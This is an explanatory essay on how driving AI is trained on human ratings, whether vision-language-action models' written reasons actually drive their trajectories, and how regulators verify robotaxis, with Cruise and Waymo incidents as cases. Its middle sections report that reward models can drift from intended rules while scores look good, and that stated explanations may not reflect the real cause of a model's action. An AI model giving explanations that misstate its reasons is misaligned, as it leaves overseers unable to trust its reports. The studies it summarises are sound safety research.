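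The more A's score exceeds B's, the more likely a rater is to choose A. Raters split evenly when the scores are equal, 73 percent choose A when it leads by 1, and 95 percent choose A when it leads by 3. Reinforcement learning then trains the car to drive in ways that score highly.

The formula assumes that every drive has one true score and that raters who disagree are making random errors. If 60 percent of people prefer that the car wait behind a cyclist and 40 percent prefer that it overtake, waiting gets the higher score. A car that maximises the score will then wait every time, not 60 percent of the time. This is majority rule, which may be the right policy. The small gap between the two scores, about 0.4, reflects how many people disagreed, but its size doesn't affect the choice of a car that only seeks the highest score.

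Developers have begun to use human ratings of difficult traffic, which is closer to everyday driving than crash dilemmas are. Waymo's public benchmark of unusual situations scores a planned path by comparing it with paths that people have rated. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) used 120 of the benchmark's rated scenes as training data to adjust how Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's model, generates a path, and kept 358 for comparing methods. Although 120 scenes is tiny beside 80,000 hours of driving, ratings applied at the end of training could determine which of several humanlike paths a car takes, so it matters who the raters are.

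### Two raters and 200 crashes

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) applied the method to crash dilemmas. They wrote 200 scenarios in which braking could no longer prevent a collision, and described each with 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and the number of people in each possible path. The program could stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. The "correct" choice was the one with the fewest casualties, which meant swerving left in 100 scenarios, staying on course in 60 and swerving right in 40.

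Two raters compared pairs of outcomes and chose the more ethical one. A reward model based on their choices supplied 70 percent of the program's reward, and fixed safety constraints supplied the rest. After training, the program agreed with the rule in only 42.5 percent of test scenarios. When the researchers removed the human feedback and trained the program directly on a reward they had written, agreement peaked at 90.3 percent.

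Mbrice and colleagues report that in about half of the scenarios the program departed from the rule and chose self-sacrifice, which the raters had tended to favour. They conclude that training on human feedback teaches the ethics people live by rather than philosophers' definitions of ethics.

The results don't support such a broad claim. Both raters came from a general college population, and Mbrice and colleagues say that the findings describe only this pair. The test set had 40 scenarios, so 42.5 percent is 17 correct answers. With so few scenarios, the true figure could be anywhere from about 28 to 58 percent. A program that always swerved left would have been right in half of the 200 scenarios. The 90.3 percent is a peak during training and doesn't correspond to a whole number of scenarios out of 40, so the two percentages may not measure quite the same thing.

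The program's errors also look partly technical. It swerved right but never left, a difference that no moral preference for self-sacrifice explains. The learned score levelled off while the true one kept falling, which a caption in the paper attributes to the reward model fitting noise in the raters' choices. The rule itself is also unclear, because the paper describes it in some places as minimising all casualties and in others as minimising pedestrian casualties. Under the pedestrian version, sacrificing a passenger to spare pedestrians would usually count as correct.

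The experiment does show one way preference learning can fail. A reward model can drift from the rule its designers intended while its reported score still looks good. The researchers noticed because they had correct answers to check against, which nobody has for ordinary driving.

### Whose driving and whose judgement?

A network that imitates all drivers will drive roughly like the average one, but the British and UN texts set the standard at a careful and competent driver. Curated data should bring the network closer to that standard, provided the curators select for careful driving and not just smooth driving. The drivers it learns from should also suit the place where the car will be used. A model trained on driving from 25 countries picks up habits from all of them, while the British draft principles require a vehicle to suit the territory where it operates.

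All the recordings come from the driver's side of the encounter, so however many hours a company collects, the people outside the car appear in the data only as objects that the driver avoided. A log can show that a driver left a cyclist 0.6 metres of space and that nothing happened, but not that the cyclist was frightened or gave up cycling afterwards.

Waymo is moving away from human examples. It says that it used to rely heavily on high-quality manual driving, but that it now has far more driverless mileage. The Critic flags poor driving in those driverless miles, engineers generate better alternatives, and the system trains on them. The company also uses feedback from riders and communities. The Critic's criteria for poor driving therefore matter more than how any particular human drove. Waymo's published list of criteria includes safety, legality, smooth progress and comfortable braking,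 but not the comfort of people outside the car.

Collecting human ratings could give those people a say, but the result depends on who takes part. Suppose 80 percent of cyclists and 40 percent of other people prefer a wide pass to a close one that saves a few seconds. If 10 percent of the raters are cyclists, only 44 percent of all raters choose the wide pass, and the car learns to pass closely. Once cyclists make up more than a quarter of the raters, the car learns to pass widely. A company therefore makes an ethical choice when it recruits raters from among its passengers, even if it changes none of their answers.

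A representative sample can still be unfair to cyclists, who are a minority almost everywhere and bear most of the risk from a close pass. Experts could be consulted instead, and the 457 ethicists Cecchini and colleagues surveyed tended to agree about everyday scenes, but they have no special claim to speak for cyclists. It would be more defensible for a regulator to set a minimum passing distance and let ratings influence only what the car does beyond it.

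### Does the stated reason explain the action?

Models like Alpamayo produce a written reason before they act, which seems to make their decisions easier to understand than those of an unreadable network. NVIDIA says that these explanations help engineers diagnose failures and also feed into its safety validation. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that some models produce the text and the trajectory from the same visual information without making one depend on the other. In those models, the explanation may sound plausible even when the decision had other causes.

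In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), Manalu, Wazir and colleagues tested whether the explanations produced by four driving models affect their trajectories. They rewrote each model's explanation to call for a different manoeuvre, kept the camera images the same, and measured how much more the trajectory shifted than it did after a paraphrase with the same meaning. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras.

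Alpamayo 1.5 responded most consistently to changes in the text's meaning. Text that contradicted its original decision moved its trajectory by an average of 0.64 metres, about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. In ORION, a research model, the same edit had no more effect than a paraphrase. A weak response makes the text a poor record of why the car acted, but it isn't necessarily a fault in the driving, since a car that followed false text over its own cameras would be dangerous.

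In another test, Manalu and colleagues checked whether unedited explanations described the trajectory correctly. When Alpamayo 1.5's explanation described going left or right, its trajectory ended on that side in 71 of 155 scenes, slightly worse than chance. This result probably exaggerates the mismatch, because many of the explanations describe small sideways moves within a lane, and over six seconds a bend in the road can easily shift the car's position more than such a move does. The trajectory of a third model, AutoVLA, matched the direction in its text in 187 of 202 scenes, yet changing the text's meaning moved the trajectory very little. The two may agree simply because both depend on the same navigation instruction.

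*VLADriveBench* (2026) reports a stronger effect for Alpamayo 1.5. On an empty simulated street, researchers inserted text about a car that wasn't there, and after 5.9 seconds the vehicle had travelled 20 metres less than it would have without the text. But the simulator's images were unlike those the model had trained on, and on another empty road the model stopped for imaginary speed bumps and animals. Text may matter more when the images are unfamiliar. The two studies disagree more about the size of the effect than about which model shows it. According to the summary in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), *VLADriveBench* also found that ORION's reasoning had no causal role.

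Understanding a scene and driving through it well also seem to be separate skills. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models which things in a scene affected the car. A green light might be the reason it was moving, a pedestrian at the kerb might become a reason to stop, and a parked van might be irrelevant. The best model answered 70.6 percent of the questions correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Models that answered more questions correctly did not tend to produce better trajectories. Training a general model to drive lowered its score by 2 to 34 percentage points.

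Developers are trying to tighten the connection between a model's explanations and its driving. NVIDIA raised agreement between the two from 0.62 to 0.85 by rewarding matches, but a model can get that reward by describing its action correctly while giving the wrong cause. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes training that directly rewards faithful reasoning, as judged by a learned critic. *Drive the Thoughts* explores comparing the explanation with the trajectory while the car is driving, which could catch an open contradiction in time to act on it.

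None of this yet lets an investigator assume that a car's explanation is true. If a car that hit a child near a school had written that it was slowing down because of the children, that statement would prove little. It would be better to remove the children from the recorded images, as Manalu and colleagues did with other objects, and run the model again to see whether it still slowed down.

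## How can anyone verify that a driving system meets the standard?

A driving model's written explanation may not give the real reason for what the car did, so regulators need other evidence. According to the Department for Transport, a company that wants to run robotaxis in a country that applies the new UN Regulation will have to present a safety case, let the authority evaluate its test methods, and run a safety management system that keeps monitoring the cars after approval.

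### The safety case

To build a safety case, the company starts from the claim that its cars pose no unreasonable risk and divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to test. One branch might deal with children near schools:

- **Claim:** outside a school at drop-off time, the car can stop for a child who steps out 6 metres ahead.
- **Argument:** the car approaches at no more than 15 mph, starts braking within 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, so it stops in 5.2 metres.
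- **Evidence:** speed records from streets outside schools, track tests of the braking delay with a child-sized dummy, and brake tests.

The arithmetic is easy to check, so an assessor should spend more time on the assumptions. If the company tested the brakes only on a dry road, and a wet road limits braking to 4 metres per second squared, the car will reach the child at about 8 mph. The speed records may cover only streets marked on the map as school zones, but Waymo's car hit the girl in Santa Monica just past the end of one. The company would then have to slow its cars in the rain and on neighbouring streets, or make a weaker claim.

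A safety case is weakest on issues that nobody thought to make a claim about, and the people who choose the claims usually want the car approved. Governments are writing guidance on what a safety case under the UN texts should contain. A draft listed by GlobalAutoRegs covers performance in ordinary, critical and failure situations, but adds no obligations beyond those in the regulations.

### Simulation, track and road

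The UN's parallel global technical regulation requires virtual, track and real-world testing, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Simulation can repeat a dangerous scene thousands of times without hurting anyone. A track test uses the real sensors and brakes, but staff can stage only a few scenes a day. Driving on public roads exposes the car to people whose behaviour is unscripted, but testers can't ethically arrange for a child to run into the road.

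For the school scene, engineers might vary the approach speed in 10 steps, the distance to the child in 10, the child's height in 5, the light in 4 and the road surface in 3. That makes 6,000 combinations, which a simulator can run overnight. A track team might run 60 of them, partly to check the simulator. If the real car needs half a metre more to stop than the simulated one, every simulated stop with less than half a metre to spare is a possible collision.

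The UN rules therefore require test environments, including virtual ones, to meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash show why such criteria are needed. They assumed perfect sensors, so their good result does not reliably show how often the real car would have detected Herzberg in the dark.

Every scenario also needs a pass mark, which can come from a reference driver model. Even with a good pass mark, a car that passed all 60 track tests could still have a true failure rate as high as 5 percent in such scenes, assuming the tests were a random sample of them.

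### Auditing the company

According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum in March 2026 that the UN texts rely more on how the company works than on tests with a pass mark.

A safety management system is the set of procedures by which a company finds hazards, assigns people to deal with them and checks that they have done so. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, it has to cover development, production, deployment and subsequent monitoring, and is subject to audit. An auditor might ask who can take the fleet off the road, how long an incident report takes to reach that person, and what happened the last time an engineer objected to a release. Without understanding the software, an auditor could have found Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators before the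 crash in Tempe.

But an auditor mainly confirms that a company has sensible procedures and that its staff follow them. Such a company can still release a bad update, so the UN texts also require companies to monitor their cars in service and report what goes wrong.

Verification depends partly on which events must be reported. The American crash-reporting order would not cover a car that drove past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act allows the government to demand data, impose sanctions and set up independent investigations, but the Department for Transport has yet to decide which measurements to use in its annual assessment of the fleet.

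### A driving test for the car

Britain and the Netherlands are both adapting methods they use to assess human drivers. The British competency framework mentioned earlier comes from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs driving tests, and the Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves vehicle types. Officials will first use it to assess applications for vehicle special orders, the permissions companies need for commercial pilots. The Department for Transport expects it to support full authorisation later.

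The Dutch plan for automated lane keeping would assess the car's driving in several categories taken from human driving standards. Its benchmark is a driver good enough to start training as an examiner, which is a much higher standard than a new licence holder has to meet.

An examiner can judge aspects of driving that collision tests don't measure, such as caution. A car can lose marks for passing a school too fast even if no child appears. Koopman found that kind of caution missing in Santa Monica. The public also understands driving tests, and participants in the British workshops themselves suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark.

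A short driving test works for people because the examiner can safely assume that a learner who gives way to one pedestrian will also recognise another wearing a different coat. Nobody can assume this of software, so a self-driving car needs a far longer test. A system that made a dangerous mistake once every 100 hours on average would have a more than 99 percent chance of completing a 40-minute drive without making one.

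A company can replace a car's software between one trip and the next, whereas a person's driving doesn't change overnight. Examiners would therefore have to repeat at least part of the test after each relevant update. They would probably do most of this in simulation, and would then have to trust that the simulator is accurate.

### What a proof can guarantee

A mathematical proof covers every situation that satisfies its assumptions, including those nobody has tested. For example, the RSS proof shows that cars never collide if they all follow its rules.

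The assumptions about other people can fail. RSS assumes a limit on how hard the car ahead can brake, but a car that runs into a stationary truck stops much faster than its brakes could manage. The assumption of correct perception can fail too. In the earlier example, with both cars at 20 metres per second, the safe gap was 22 metres. If the sensors measure 22 metres when the real gap is 20, the following car obeys the rule but, in the case the formula covers, still hits the car ahead at about 11 mph.

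Engineers can add a run-time monitor, software that checks each planned trajectory against such rules before the car follows it. If the trajectory fails, the monitor substitutes a fallback, such as braking in the lane. The monitor can also check some of the assumptions and respond when they no longer hold, for instance by increasing the safe gap when the tyres begin to slip. However, it can't protect a pedestrian the sensors never detected.

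Adding a second, separate detection system makes a car less likely to miss a pedestrian. If each system misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same person only once in a million. But if one miss in 100 has a cause that affects both systems, such as low sun or an unusual posture, both will miss about one person in 90,000, roughly eleven times as many. A company can prove what its monitor does with the objects on its list of detected objects, but it needs ordinary testing to show that the list is right.

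The fallback also depends on braking or pulling over being safer than continuing. That is usually true, but it was not for a Cruise car in San Francisco in October 2023.

### Testing for fairness

None of these methods, as companies normally use them, reveals how a car distributes risk between people. Four kinds of evidence could help:

| Evidence | What it could reveal | Does a regulator require it? |
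|---|---|---|
| Paired scenarios | Whether the car protects similar people equally well | None discussed here is known to |
| Measured passing distances | How much room the car gives cyclists and pedestrians | Not as a fleet statistic |
| Risk by group | Whether one group's safety improves at another's expense | The British draft has a principle but no measure |
| Reasons for a manoeuvre | Which prediction or priority led to it | NHTSA can demand them in an investigation |

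A paired scenario is a scene that engineers run twice with one difference. In the first run an adult walks across the road, and in the second a wheelchair user crosses at the same place, speed and time of day. If a car going 30 mph starts braking 0.2 seconds later for the wheelchair user, it travels 2.7 metres farther before it begins to slow.

To find the cause, the engineers can repeat both runs and give the planner the correct objects without using the cameras. If the difference disappears, perception caused it, and if it remains, the planner treats the two people differently. A simulated wheelchair may look less realistic on camera than a simulated pedestrian, so the engineers need to confirm any difference that comes from perception on a test track.

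Some differences in how a car treats people are fair. The European expert group wanted cars to take extra care around children, for example, so a company should have to declare in advance which differences it intends. Inspectors could also use paired scenarios to enforce the German ban on weighing personal features. They could simulate an unavoidable crash, change only a pedestrian's age, and see whether the car changes course.

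Passing distances are easier to measure, since the cars already record where everything around them is. Regulators should ask for the closest few percent of passes, because an average can hide very close ones. A fleet that leaves 1.6 metres in 95 passes out of 100 and 0.6 metres in the other five still averages 1.55 metres. In Britain, regulators can compare the distances with the Highway Code, which advises drivers to leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres at speeds up to 30 mph. The first draft principle requires cars to follow the Code.

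Measuring risk separately for each group of road users requires far more data than measuring overall risk. Waymo's cars have driven enough to compare the injuries they cause to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists with those human drivers cause, but injuries to wheelchair users or small children are too few to compare. Near misses are more common and could be used instead if research first shows that they predict injuries.

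The department left explainability out of the British principles because it thinks other parts of the framework can deal with it better. NHTSA has gone further in one investigation. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter about school buses, required Waymo to supply video of each incident, synchronised with a display of the car's planned paths and its predictions of where other people would go, and to explain briefly the decisions that led to each collision or possible traffic violation. Failure to respond promptly and fully can cost a company up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series.

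The plans and predictions are better evidence than a sentence written by a driving model, because investigators can compare them with what happened. But NHTSA can ask only about incidents that somebody has noticed.

### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but hit her too. Cruise said in a recall report to NHTSA the next month that its car had misread the impact as a collision from the side. After stopping, the car tried to pull out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

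Pulling over after a minor collision is normally sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. Cruise's engineers had programmed their system to do this but had given it no reliable way to recognise exceptions. A scenario test that ends at impact would not reveal the fault, and neither would a planner that calculates only the harm of the first collision. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after such a crash. It estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so ordinary test driving would have been unlikely to produce one.

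Regulators then had trouble finding out what had happened. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise showed it a video on 3 October that ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. The department suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. NHTSA found that Cruise's written crash reports had left out the dragging. In September 2024, the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty and to report more about its operations for at least two years.

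### School buses in Austin

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report that a Waymo had stopped for a bus and then driven around it, close to children getting off. The agency thought similar incidents had probably occurred, since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *PE25013 Open Resume*.

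Waymo explained the cause in its recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. This had caused no trouble at school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A car waiting for a bus could then calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road.

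The first known case occurred on 22 September, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring. The company decided on an urgent fix 38 days later and installed it in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Austin's school district had counted 19 illegal passes by 24 November. That day, NHTSA official Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo whether it had a suitable software fix and whether it would stop driving at times when children were boarding, as the district had requested.

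The violations continued after the fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on East Oltorf Street. It then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

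No test of the driving software alone would have caught that error, because a person made it. A safety case for a robotaxi therefore has to cover what the remote staff can see, how long they have to answer and what the car does if their answer contradicts its sensors. For example, a car that has detected flashing red lights could refuse to move on one assistant's instruction alone.

Five human drivers passed the same bus. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people do this. A regulator who used the average driver as the standard might have found the company's cars acceptable. But a careful and competent driver would have waited, as the car did until it received the wrong answer.

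Another Waymo passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 cars to investigate whether a recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires somebody to record the violation. NHTSA had asked how often each car encountered a stopped school bus, a number that would let anyone work out how often the cars fail.

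### Closed lanes

In the spring of 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into roadworks on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one case on 11 April and five on 19 April in Phoenix, when cars drove past ramp closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced what it called operational mitigations. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

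According to the report, this happened because the cars sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles for new software meant to recognise the zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car down when it might be in one. The company began installing the software on 16 June, started to resume freeway service on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

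On 5 November three Waymos drove into an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's DMV restricted the company's permit on 11 November, calling its driverless freeway operations an imminent hazard to public safety (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every state. Nobody was hurt in the construction zones.

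On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, which together cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall. The other concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand, and it followed a collision. A Waymo had obeyed an officer's signal, but then something briefly hid the officer from view (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). Waymo had finished the update for this recall on 6 November.

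These faults resemble those in the Cruise and school bus cases. Each time, a rule that was reasonable by itself took priority when it shouldn't have: clear the road after a crash, don't block a bus, avoid other hazards on the freeway. An examiner who tested each rule separately could have passed all of them. Engineers therefore need to test the rules in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly. The 15 rules in nuTonomy's software make 105 pairs, while the 200 that its engineers thought a whole state would need make 19,900. A simulator could handle that many, but a trained network has no list of rules to pair.

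### Who should do the checking?

The best argument for American self-certification is that the company knows its system better than anyone and can repair it quickly. Waymo installed the school-bus fix across its fleet in 12 days without waiting for approval. If an authority had to approve every release first, cars could keep driving with a known fault for months.

The drawback of self-certification is that the public depends on the company to find its own faults and describe them honestly. Cruise gave an incomplete description. In Austin, much of the evidence came from outside the company, from the school district's count of violations and its bus cameras. Self-certification is even weaker for driving than for brakes or lights, because there is no federal driving standard to certify against.

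Type approval, the European system, requires a company to show that its driving system meets the standard before the public is exposed to the cars. Under the UN agreement, one approval can also let the company sell in many countries, which the Department for Transport expects to lower costs and spread safety technology faster. But when countries accept each other's approvals, one lenient authority can affect all of them. A company has reason to apply wherever officials interpret a standard as loose as "careful and competent" most generously. An approval also covers only the software that the authority examined. An authority that had approved Waymo's software in July 2025 would not have found the fault introduced in August.

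An independent audit can supply expertise that a small authority lacks. The workshop participants in Britain trusted independent certification or audits more than any other evidence. An audit's value depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. If the company does, an auditor who refuses to approve a safety case may lose a client. Auditors may also review only documents and never see the car drive. The UN texts reduce the conflict of interest by making the audit part of an official approval, so governments don't have to choose between the two.

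Independent checking would be particularly useful after a recall. Waymo had finished installing its school-bus fix 23 days before it filed the recall, and the main evidence that the fix worked was the company's own validation. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the NTSB's final report to take another 12 to 24 months. A testing body with recordings of the Austin incidents could replay them to the new software within days, varying the position of the bus, the children and the traffic. Waymo could still install an urgent fix at once, since the check would come afterwards and determine whether the cars could keep driving near school buses.

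California's freeway order comes close to this arrangement. The DMV left Waymo's cars on ordinary streets, where their crash record is good, and barred them only from freeways, where they had failed repeatedly. To regain freeway access, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Public reports of the order do not include a threshold for reliability. If the department wanted 95 percent confidence that the cars wrongly enter fewer than one in every 1,000 closed lanes they meet, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a mistake. Waymo says it is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, which would be a safe way to collect those encounters.
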